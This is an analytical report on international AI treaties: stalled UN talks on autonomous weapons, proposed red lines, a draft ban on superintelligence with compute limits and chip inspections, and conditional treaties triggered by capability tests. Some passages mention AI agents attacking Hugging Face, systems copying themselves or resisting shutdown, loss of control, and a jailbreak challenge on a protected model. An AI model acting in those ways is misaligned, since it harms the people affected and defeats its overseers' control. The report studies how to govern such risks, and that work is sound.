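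Løvold's headline blames both countries, and both did oppose a mandate for binding rules. But all the reported refusals on the last night came from Russia. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* described where the talks stood before the overnight agreement, so it reported a failure while other outlets reported a deal.

Reports also give very different numbers of supporters, mostly because they count different things.

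| States | What they supported |
|---|---|
| 42 (September 2025) | Negotiating in the CCW on the basis of the draft elements |
| More than 70 (by March 2026) | The same |
| More than 95 (November 2026) | A treaty, in statements at the review conference |
| 130 (October 2026) | A treaty, on a list that campaigners keep |
| 163 (October 2026) | Negotiating "an instrument", in a UN vote |

The largest figure, 163 states, comes from a vote in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. On 29 October it called on the CCW's parties to advance to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and nine states abstained, including China. At least 35 of the 163 supporters are not parties to the CCW, which has only 128. The word "instrument" also covers non-binding texts, so the vote does not show that 163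 states want a treaty. The figure of 130 is better evidence of support for a treaty, although it comes from campaigners, and a state can endorse a general position without accepting any particular ban.

### Why there is still no treaty

The consensus rule weakened the text. Most of the states that spoke in Geneva wanted a protocol, and they gave up one phrase after another to keep Russia from blocking everything. The rule had already disrupted earlier meetings. Russia's objections to civil society groups forced the CCW's 2024 annual meeting to proceed informally, as Varella (2024) describes in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, and the 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. But while consensus lets a reluctant state block an agreement, it doesn't explain why the state wants to. The same convention, also working by consensus,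 banned blinding lasers in 1995 after the United States changed its mind.

Great-power interest is the most likely explanation. Russia and the United States both see military value in autonomous weapons, and both say existing law is adequate. Their resistance is still a little surprising, because they could have let other states negotiate a CCW protocol and would not have been bound by it unless they joined. Unlike sceptics who doubt the value of a treaty without the major powers, they may have expected a protocol to constrain them anyway, through pressure from allies or by changing what other states regard as acceptable.

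It is less clear how much delay contributed. Russia, the United States and Israel were already resisting treaty negotiations in 2018, well before the mass use of drones in Ukraine, so an earlier deadline would probably have met the same opposition. Support for a treaty also grew as the weapons spread, with the number of states ready to negotiate rising from 42 to over 70 within months. But delay gave armies time to find a use for autonomy, which has made it harder to give up. An early ban might have stopped demand for autonomy from growing, as the laser protocol seems to have done. Or armies might have abandoned the ban once jamming made autonomy valuable, as they abandoned the ban on bombing from balloons.

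Moving the talks would help to distinguish between these explanations. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. Russia says using another forum would be counterproductive. If consensus is the main obstacle, the Assembly should produce a treaty fairly quickly, with the prohibitions dropped in Geneva. Similarly, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales, at a consensus conference in 2013, the Assembly adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3.

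If great-power interest matters most, the Assembly could still adopt a treaty, but the main military powers would stay out. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons had 122 votes in favour, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be more like the nuclear ban, at least at first. It could still restrict the many states that joined and the companies there that supply parts or software.

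If delay has done the most damage, some medium-sized military powers are likely to resist strict rules too, even though they have no veto, because they now make or rely on these weapons. Ukraine and South Korea are the main test cases. Both wanted to keep "lethal" in the definition, and Ukraine is fighting a war in which a drone that depends on a radio link may be useless.

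## Proposals to prohibit AI that does not yet exist

Armies were already using autonomous weapons before states agreed to draft an instrument on them. Other proposals would impose prohibitions before a danger from AI arises. The narrowest would forbid a particular use, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Others would forbid certain behaviors by AI systems, such as copying themselves without permission. The most ambitious would forbid anyone from building superintelligence.

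### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty, has no inspectors, and does not cover the other nuclear powers. But it is easy to understand, because it concerns only who must make one decision. Determining whether a state has handed that decision to an AI system does not require measuring how capable the system is.

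The statement also leaves a lot out. Suppose a computer analyses radar data, reports an incoming attack and recommends a response, and the president has six minutes to decide. This would be consistent with the statement because a human still makes the decision, even if the president has no real basis for disagreeing with the computer. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for international limits on AI, gives the example of a broader rule that would also keep AI out of "critical command-and-control decisions", which might cover the computer's warning. The campaign says the two countries have already accepted this principle, but it goes somewhat further than what the presidents agreed.

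### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the campaign at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and run it together. Its first signatories included more than 200 prominent figures, among them senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). The number later passed 300. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines and have them working, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

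The organisers left the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats, but they published examples. Several concern uses, including nuclear launch, social scoring and autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Others concern the behaviour of AI systems, and would prohibit:

- the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure
- the deployment of systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction
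- the development or deployment of systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation
- the development of systems that nobody can shut down immediately if humans lose control of them

A person can comply with a ban on a use of AI by not using it that way, but to comply with a ban on a behaviour, a developer has to know what its system will do, including things nobody asked for. In 2026 autonomous agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A list of forbidden uses would be poorly suited to an incident like that, which is a good reason to want rules on behaviour as well.

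The proposed prohibitions depend on evidence that developers may not be able to provide. The IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing, would require developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Only tests are realistic for today's large models, and a test can fail to detect an ability the model has.

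Some of the examples would prohibit an ability even if the system never uses it, such as a model's ability to copy itself without permission. The campaign cites forecasts that AI might be able to replicate autonomously as early as late 2025, with a median of 2027. By the time a treaty took effect, companies might already be selling models that it prohibited, and governments would have to have them withdrawn or weaken the rule.

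The rule on shutdown has a similar problem. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in September 2026 that anyone who claims "absolute control of the kill switch is fooling you", according to Prokerala's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026). If he is right, a strict reading of the rule would prohibit some systems already in use. It would also be hard to reconcile with models that anyone can download, because no developer can switch off every copy.

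### Whether states met the deadline

States are almost certain to miss the campaign's deadline of 31 December 2026. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for common safety limits and independent verification in September. On 24 November, António Guterres asked for safeguards within a year, well past the campaign's deadline, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the Geneva talks had just ended without a commitment to binding limits on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples.

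The organisers had also described a more modest outcome for the end of 2026, in which either the General Assembly would welcome a set of red lines and invite negotiations, or a group of willing states would launch treaty talks. Neither appears to have happened by early December. The closest step was the statement that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September, set out in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories want an international body to monitor AI safety, as well as mandatory testing. But the statement sets no capability thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

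*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) describes how governments and AI companies promised in November to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. These promises could help states find out when a red line is close, but they do not prohibit anything.

Fifteen months was too short for an enforceable agreement. Even the ban on blinding lasers, which has no inspectors, took Sweden and the Red Cross nine years to prepare. The campaign has had more success in narrowing the subject. Its organisers say the same six areas came up at each of their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety.

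### A draft ban on superintelligence

People who agree on little else support a ban on building superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, notes in the online magazine Persuasion that Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, both called for one in 2025. It is unclear from such calls what an inspector would look for.

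*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed attempt to explain how to prohibit AI that does not yet exist. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. Their 15-article draft would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

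The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test a model against that definition, and a treaty that applied only once a model met it would be useless. So the draft adds a legal presumption that any developer who exceeds the agreed limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The parties also promise not to allow activities that "materially advance" towards it, because nobody knows how much more progress would produce it.

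Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they think nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore propose limits on things that inspectors can count, set below the level at which they expect danger. They compare this to a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

| Training computation | Rule |
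|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve in advance |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from approved exceptions |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and developers who exceed the EU's threshold only have to meet extra duties. A developer could train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 2.4 trillion tokens before reaching the limit, compared with the 15 trillion that Meta and others have used for large models. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models were already above the limit. Their owners could keep running them but not improve them much. The exceptions could include medical technology and self-driving cars.

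Between the two main limits, developers could use only training methods on an approved list. Unlike a ban on named techniques, an approved list also excludes methods not yet invented, but it blocks harmless new ones until officials approve them.

### Chips and research

The limits on training would be ineffective if anyone could train a model in secret. The draft therefore requires owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, to keep them in facilities that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

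Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeated samples of the work to check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. If they could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Officials would also track new chips from the factory, and the agreement's governing council could cap how many the world makes each year.

The draft is weakest against small hidden sites. By the same calculation, 1,000 chips would reach the upper limit in about 12 days, and satellites would probably miss a site of that size, so governments would have to find it through sales records, informers and intelligence work. The draft gives them 120 days to locate and register every group of more than 16 chips, but under its own timetable the smallest groups would take until the second year. One forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would probably not produce anything dangerous, since many existing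 models were trained with more computation. A hidden site would become a serious threat if its operators could repeat such runs or had much better methods.

The draft restricts research to keep developers from finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could do with 10^24 FLOP what once took 2.7 × 10^25. The transformer design behind today's language models may alone have been worth about two years of such progress.

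Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the parties would have to prevent or supervise research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, helps developers spread training across many sites, or improves AI chips. They could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

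### Inspection, outsiders and entry by stages

Under the draft, the United States and China would start as the only members of the governing council, which would decide by consensus. If a party suspected a secret site, the council could order an inspection within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But either country could veto an inspection on its own territory, and the two countries' intelligence agencies would have to make up for blocked inspections. The draft also offers asylum to people who report violations, which might be more useful than inspections against a government determined to hide something.

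*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but would create a new agency to run the system. The agency's 15-member council could order inspections by majority vote, which removes the veto but makes either power less likely to join.

States outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If such a state tried to build superintelligence, the parties could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. The parties would agree in advance not to treat this as aggression. A state that left the agreement would first have to give up or disable its monitored chips, and could still face an attack.

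The legal basis for these attacks is weak. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". States already dispute whether this right covers an attack that is about to begin, and training a model is much further from an armed attack. A state outside the agreement would not have consented to the draft's wider reading of the right.

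Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, so they sketch a possible path in six stages. In the first, which resembles the 2024 nuclear statement, the United States and China would renounce certain uses of AI, including first use of AI cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. They would then exchange confidential information about powerful systems and give notice of large training runs. Next, they would negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them before bringing the full agreement into force. The last two stages are research into making superintelligence safe and, eventually, building it.

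### The case for acting before the danger is visible

Most failed regulation can be corrected, but Scher and colleagues argue that misaligned superintelligence, a system that pursues goals harmful to humanity, would leave no chance to try again. They point out that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty is widely considered a success although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. A single such failure would defeat a ban on superintelligence. They consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and say that many experts put the risk at about that level. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperforms people at every task, so most gave a lower figure.

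If harm is irreversible and a late rule can avoid none of the loss, r equals 1, and even an imprecise early rule has some value. With a 10% chance of a loss of 1000, an early rule that avoids 40% of it is worth adopting if a needless rule would cause a loss of less than about 44 (0.1 × 1000 × 0.4 / 0.9).

But r equals 1 only if "late" means after someone has built superintelligence. States might wait two years, learn more and still act in time. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so states might wait too long without knowing it. Chips would also spread in the meantime, and governments might build secret data centres. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to control how people ran it as well as how they trained new ones, which would be far more intrusive. These are good reasons to begin tracking chips now, but weaker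 reasons to stop all large training runs now, because stopping them would sacrifice much more if the danger turns out to be distant.

Scher and colleagues also reject two less demanding plans. One is to build defences as dangers appear, which they think would fail against threats such as biological weapons, where attack may be easier than defence. The other is to have AI do the research that would make later AI safe. They doubt that early systems would be both capable and trustworthy enough to do this.

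### Objections to a ban on superintelligence

Inspectors would enforce the numerical limits rather than the definition, so the lack of an agreed definition matters less than it otherwise would. It is still a problem for research, because two governments could honestly disagree about whether a new training method "materially advances" towards superintelligence. For example, a method developed for a medical model might also improve general-purpose ones. The draft leaves such cases to officials, whose decisions either power could veto.

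A long halt would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with losses for industry and financial markets, but reply that existing models would keep running and narrow systems could still improve. Their reply addresses the fear that a ban would switch AI off, but not the objection that better general-purpose models might help cure diseases sooner. Whether a halt is worth these losses depends on how likely one thinks catastrophe is, which the draft cannot settle.

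The agreement could concentrate power, since governments would track researchers and chips. The reply is that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled the first obedient superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten people, might gain unrivalled power. This is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. It also does not address the power the draft gives the United States and China over all other governments, since the two could amend the agreement for every member by themselves. Balakrishnan wants any lasting arrangement to give every state a meaningful role, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, but this agreement would not do that.

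Evasion is a more serious technical objection, and Scher and colleagues largely concede it. If training keeps getting cheaper, people could eventually train dangerous AI on ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor. Miotti warns that this might happen within a few years. The ban on research is meant to prevent it, but a few people with common hardware could work on a new approach unnoticed.

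The draft lets people go on running existing models, based on a judgment in August 2025 that these models could not do much to advance AI research. That judgment is already dated, because by November 2026 METR's researchers were attributing most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Under the draft, a company could keep such a model running in a monitored data centre and use it for forbidden research. Inspectors would now have to check what models are working on, and Scher and colleagues could not estimate how difficult that would be.

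Governments also have little incentive to join. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist, but expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger. In his September 2026 speech to the General Assembly, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. Even the leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement that week did not ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek news report. Offering members chips would attract smaller countries, but it means little to the two countries that matter most, because the United States already designs most of the world's AI chips and China is building its own supply chain.

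Balakrishnan told the same Assembly that "it is too late to call for a halt", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. His reasons were the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. Both reasons are political, and the concentration of the chip industry suggests that a halt would be technically possible. His view still looks right as a forecast of what governments will accept in the next few years.

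Balakrishnan would instead keep developing AI while adding tests before release, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways for people to intervene. States could agree on these much sooner. But people can intervene only if they have the kind of control that Balakrishnan himself doubts developers have, and he calls losing it "a very real risk". His safeguards would fail when they are most needed if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, but if they are wrong, the halt would have given up decades of progress for no benefit.

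## Treaties designed to change as AI changes

States can sign an AI treaty before they agree on how dangerous AI will become. The treaty can start with duties most governments already accept and include a procedure for tightening, replacing or ending them later. Drafters of environmental, shipping and weapons treaties have tried several such procedures, with very uneven results. A newer idea for AI is the conditional rule, in which states agree in advance on a duty that begins only if something happens, such as a model showing a dangerous ability in tests.

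### Framework conventions and protocols

A framework convention sets out aims and general duties, creates institutions, and leaves specific duties to later treaties called protocols. A state that has joined the convention can still refuse to join a protocol.

The UN climate convention of 1992 aimed to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere but set no binding cuts. Villalobos and Maas note in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that its two main follow-up treaties, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, took effect 11 and 22 years after it did. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer was just as vague, yet the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible for ozone loss, took effect only four months after the convention did. Both conventions had the same structure, so structure cannot explain the difference. A few companies made most of the ozone-destroying chemicals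 and could develop substitutes, whereas every economy burned fossil fuels. Frontier AI also comes from a few companies, but they have no substitute for it that they could sell instead.

Vague duties can also make matters worse if governments treat them as the most they have to do. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states usually choose a framework convention because they are already deadlocked, so its protocols are likely to be slow too.

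In 2024 Villalobos and Maas proposed a hybrid convention for AI that would contain detailed, verifiable duties wherever states already agree and general ones elsewhere. It would also list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates, and could offer market access to states that comply. Villalobos and Maas hope a single broad treaty would prevent a split between an American-led agreement on model safety and a Chinese-led one on sharing AI's benefits.

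Their precedent is the 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which regulated shipments in detail and left liability for later. The parties adopted a liability protocol in 1999, but 25 years later it still lacked the ratifications it needed to take effect. Deadlines might not have helped, because a state can satisfy a duty to negotiate without reaching an agreement.

Villalobos and Maas may also overestimate how much states agree on. They suggest that the detailed part could ban highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning, but the UN resolutions they cite commit states only to AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy". Such a ban might cover products already on sale, because public models can now complete tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours.

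In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked states at the UN General Assembly to explore "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", and Turkey's president made a similar call, according to The Straits Times. Balakrishnan also suggested an institution that would set technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does, and verify compliance, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. CNA reports that he wanted countries to start by developing comparable tests and ways to report serious incidents quickly across borders.

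The proposal has no list of protocols and no timetable. Balakrishnan himself told reporters that it was too early to say whether a convention was necessary. But comparable tests and incident reports would suit the detailed part of a hybrid treaty, because states could agree on them without first agreeing on what to prohibit.

### Limits that the parties can adjust

The Montreal Protocol originally required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

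They could act quickly because the protocol distinguishes adjustments from amendments. An adjustment changes the limit or the date for a chemical that the protocol already controls. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment then binds every party, including those that voted against it, about six months after official notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

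An AI treaty could treat a computing threshold the same way. The parties could move it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP at a single meeting, but they would need an amendment to start counting the computation a model uses after training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several proposals for such revisions. One would have the parties meet at least once a year, while other researchers recommend revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. Even the Montreal Protocol's six-month delay would be long for AI, because at METR's doubling rate, the length of task that models can complete roughly triples in that time.

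Adjustable limits work only if states vote to set them well. Under the 1946 whaling convention, a three-quarters majority can change the catch limits, but a state that objects within 90 days is exempt. For many years the whaling countries kept the limits far above what whale populations could sustain. In 1982 the majority voted to halt commercial whaling, but Norway objected and still hunts whales legally.

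### Consent by silence

The rules in shipping treaties once hardly changed. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment needed the acceptance of two-thirds of the parties. Governments adopted several amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect.

The 1974 version of the convention reversed the presumption, so an amendment to most of its technical rules now takes effect on a set date, usually about two years away, unless enough governments object. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties together have at least half the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise, a state that objects exempts only itself. This procedure, known as tacit acceptance, allowed states to adopt new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, after the September 11 attacks, and bring them into force in July 2004.

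Tacit acceptance works best for changes that few governments care enough to oppose. When a change is expensive, opponents try to stop it before adoption. In October 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization were due to adopt a charge on ship emissions but voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

The tonnage rule would also be awkward to copy. If an AI treaty counted computing power the way the shipping convention counts tonnage, the United States could probably block any change alone. If it counted only the number of states, a majority of countries without frontier developers could change the rules for the few that have them, and those few might refuse to join.

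### Definitions based on purpose

Drafters can avoid some revisions by defining the items a treaty covers by their purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, whatever their origin. The convention predates genetic engineering but still covers engineered viruses.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combines a definition of this kind with lists. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that suit that purpose. The lists, called schedules, name the chemicals that companies must declare and inspectors may check. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent. No schedule listed Novichoks at the time, but the definition already made them illegal as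 weapons. The parties added them to the schedules in 2019.

The weakness of these definitions is that an inspector cannot see a purpose. The same laboratory can develop vaccines or weapons, so outsiders often have to infer its purpose from what it makes and how much. A laboratory might need a few grams of anthrax to test a vaccine, but it would not need a tonne. The biological convention also has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while it was a party.

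An AI treaty might prohibit models "of types and with abilities that have no justification for peaceful purposes". That would cover a model trained only to design nerve agents, but probably not a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking, because defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws. Quantity is less informative for models, since anyone with a copy can make more. The number of chips running the model might partly substitute for quantity, although a legitimate security company could also need many.

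### Review dates, expiry dates and exits

Many treaties require the parties to meet periodically and review how the agreement is working, but do not require them to change anything. The 2015 and 2022 review conferences of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty ended without an agreed final document. The November 2026 review conference on autonomous weapons extended the talks by two years without committing states to binding rules. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) notes that any rules states propose could turn out to be optional. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, according to the Los Angeles Times.

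An expiry date puts more pressure on governments, because the rule lapses if they do nothing. It also gives a dissatisfied state an easy way to escape the rule.

| Treaty | Duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Japan gave two years' notice in 1934, which ended the treaty |
| Nuclear non-proliferation treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a decision on extension | The parties extended it indefinitely in 1995 |
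| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 more | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired |

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed these and several other agreements. None defines the conditions under which it would have achieved its purpose and could end. Their clauses mostly cover how a state may leave before then.

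Arms control treaties often allow a country to withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and that country usually decides whether they have. North Korea used such a clause to leave the non-proliferation treaty in 2003, though many states do not accept that its withdrawal was valid. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally prevents a party from leaving without the others' consent. The convention makes a narrow exception for an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks this exception might apply to an AI treaty if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the parties.

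### Starting with soft law

States can also start with non-binding rules, learn from using them and turn them into a treaty later. In 1985 the IAEA published guidelines on what governments should tell their neighbours after a release of radioactive material. The Soviet Union did not promptly warn its neighbours after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. In September, states adopted a binding convention on early notification, which took effect in October. They moved that quickly partly because experts had already worked out much of the content.

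Several proposals for AI take a similar approach. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that states should begin with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reports that he also proposed common tests, an incident-reporting system, and verification that keeps pace with the technology. The British prime minister prefers to develop safety standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027.

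Even non-binding texts can divide governments. On 25 November 2026, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. If states disagree this much about where to discuss AI, starting with soft law may not save much time.

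Chernobyl is also a troubling precedent because the guidelines became law only after a disaster. Scholefield and colleagues accept that governments may act only after visible harm, so they want countries to set up incident reporting now. They still prefer a treaty, because they think the possible harm is too severe to rely on voluntary promises.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a conditional AI safety treaty that would let developers train large models unless official testers found an unacceptable risk.

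A model would come under supervision if its training used more computing power than a set threshold. Government AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold. They would also test the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the states would have to make sure the model's development paused. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used.

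The treaty would cover military as well as civilian models. Scholefield and colleagues say it would be effective only with both the United States and China. Unlike some earlier proposals, it has no exemption for an international laboratory.

The division of labour is sensible because the institutes would judge the science and governments would enforce the result. But Scholefield and colleagues do not specify what happens if the institutes disagree or how long a pause lasts. They also acknowledge that testing is immature and quote the British institute's statement that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

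It is also hard to decide which result should trigger a pause. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who observes that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti recommends first identifying what evidence would convince a government to intervene, then designing tests that could provide it. For example, a controlled trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon would be more convincing than a quiz, but much slower.

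The Finnish and Norwegian statement, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, proposes a weaker conditional rule, under which an institution could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting, where governments would still have to decide what to do.

### When a limit should be relaxed

Finke examines when states should lift a limit already in force. The paper assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training computation. A relaxation condition is an event that allows the parties to raise the cap, probably in a series of small steps.

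Finke assesses each possible condition by whether it tracks the real danger, whether states can tell when it has been met, how much freedom it leaves governments, and whether earlier treaties have used it. The table shows Finke's ratings of four conditions on the first three criteria.

| Condition for raising the cap | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium |
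| No serious AI incidents have occurred | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium |

Each condition could cause problems. If the cap is due to expire on a known date, developers can prepare to expand as soon as it does. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident, and an incident-free period under the cap is poor evidence that AI would be safe without it. If the joint project required a particular country's participation, that country could keep the cap in place by staying out. The high rating for verifying incidents also seems generous, since Finke notes that it can be unclear whether the AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused the harm.

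Progress in safety tracks the danger most closely but is hard to define. Finke considers measuring it by mathematical guarantees, a full account of the concepts a model uses internally, or resistance to misuse. In one experiment on resistance to misuse, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions, and none got answers to all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limit after the first result would have done so too soon.

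Because nobody can yet write a good condition for raising the cap, Finke recommends an agreement in two stages. The cap would apply immediately for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions. The parties would then decide whether to accept them. If they could not agree, they could extend the first stage by two years or let the agreement end. In the ozone treaties, by contrast, states postponed the limits themselves until they knew more.

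The agreement is weakest in its fifth year. If the conditions and an extension both need every party's acceptance, a state that wants to be free of the cap can refuse both. Finke mentions that the consent of a chosen subset of parties could be enough, which would solve this problem but make the agreement less attractive to the states left out.

Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If an outsider began building one to catch up, the parties would have just enough time to leave and respond. If no outsider could compete, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

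### A 90-day stop, from finding to release

Suppose that the United States, China and 40 other countries agree that they must all stop every training run above 10^26 FLOP for 90 days if two independent testers find that a model can break into a defended computer network without human help. An annex describes the test network and the tools the model may use. Each tester must let the model try ten times, and five successes count as a finding.

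In March, the safety institute in the developer's home country tests a new model, which succeeds six times. The home government could then block the process by keeping the result secret. It could also refuse to send the model abroad, since Scholefield and colleagues note that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country. One remedy is to presume that a model above the limit has the ability unless two testers, at least one of them foreign, have examined it. This would give the developer a reason to cooperate.

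A foreign institute runs the same test and records four successes. The company argues that the first result was a fluke. That is possible, because a model that succeeds in half its attempts is quite likely to produce either result. Under the treaty, the model therefore goes to a third tester. The table shows how the number of testers affects the chance of a stop, assuming all attempts are independent.

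| Model's true success rate | One tester is enough | Both of two must agree | A third breaks a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (should trigger a stop) | 83% | 70% | 93% |
| 40% (should not) | 37% | 13% | 31% |

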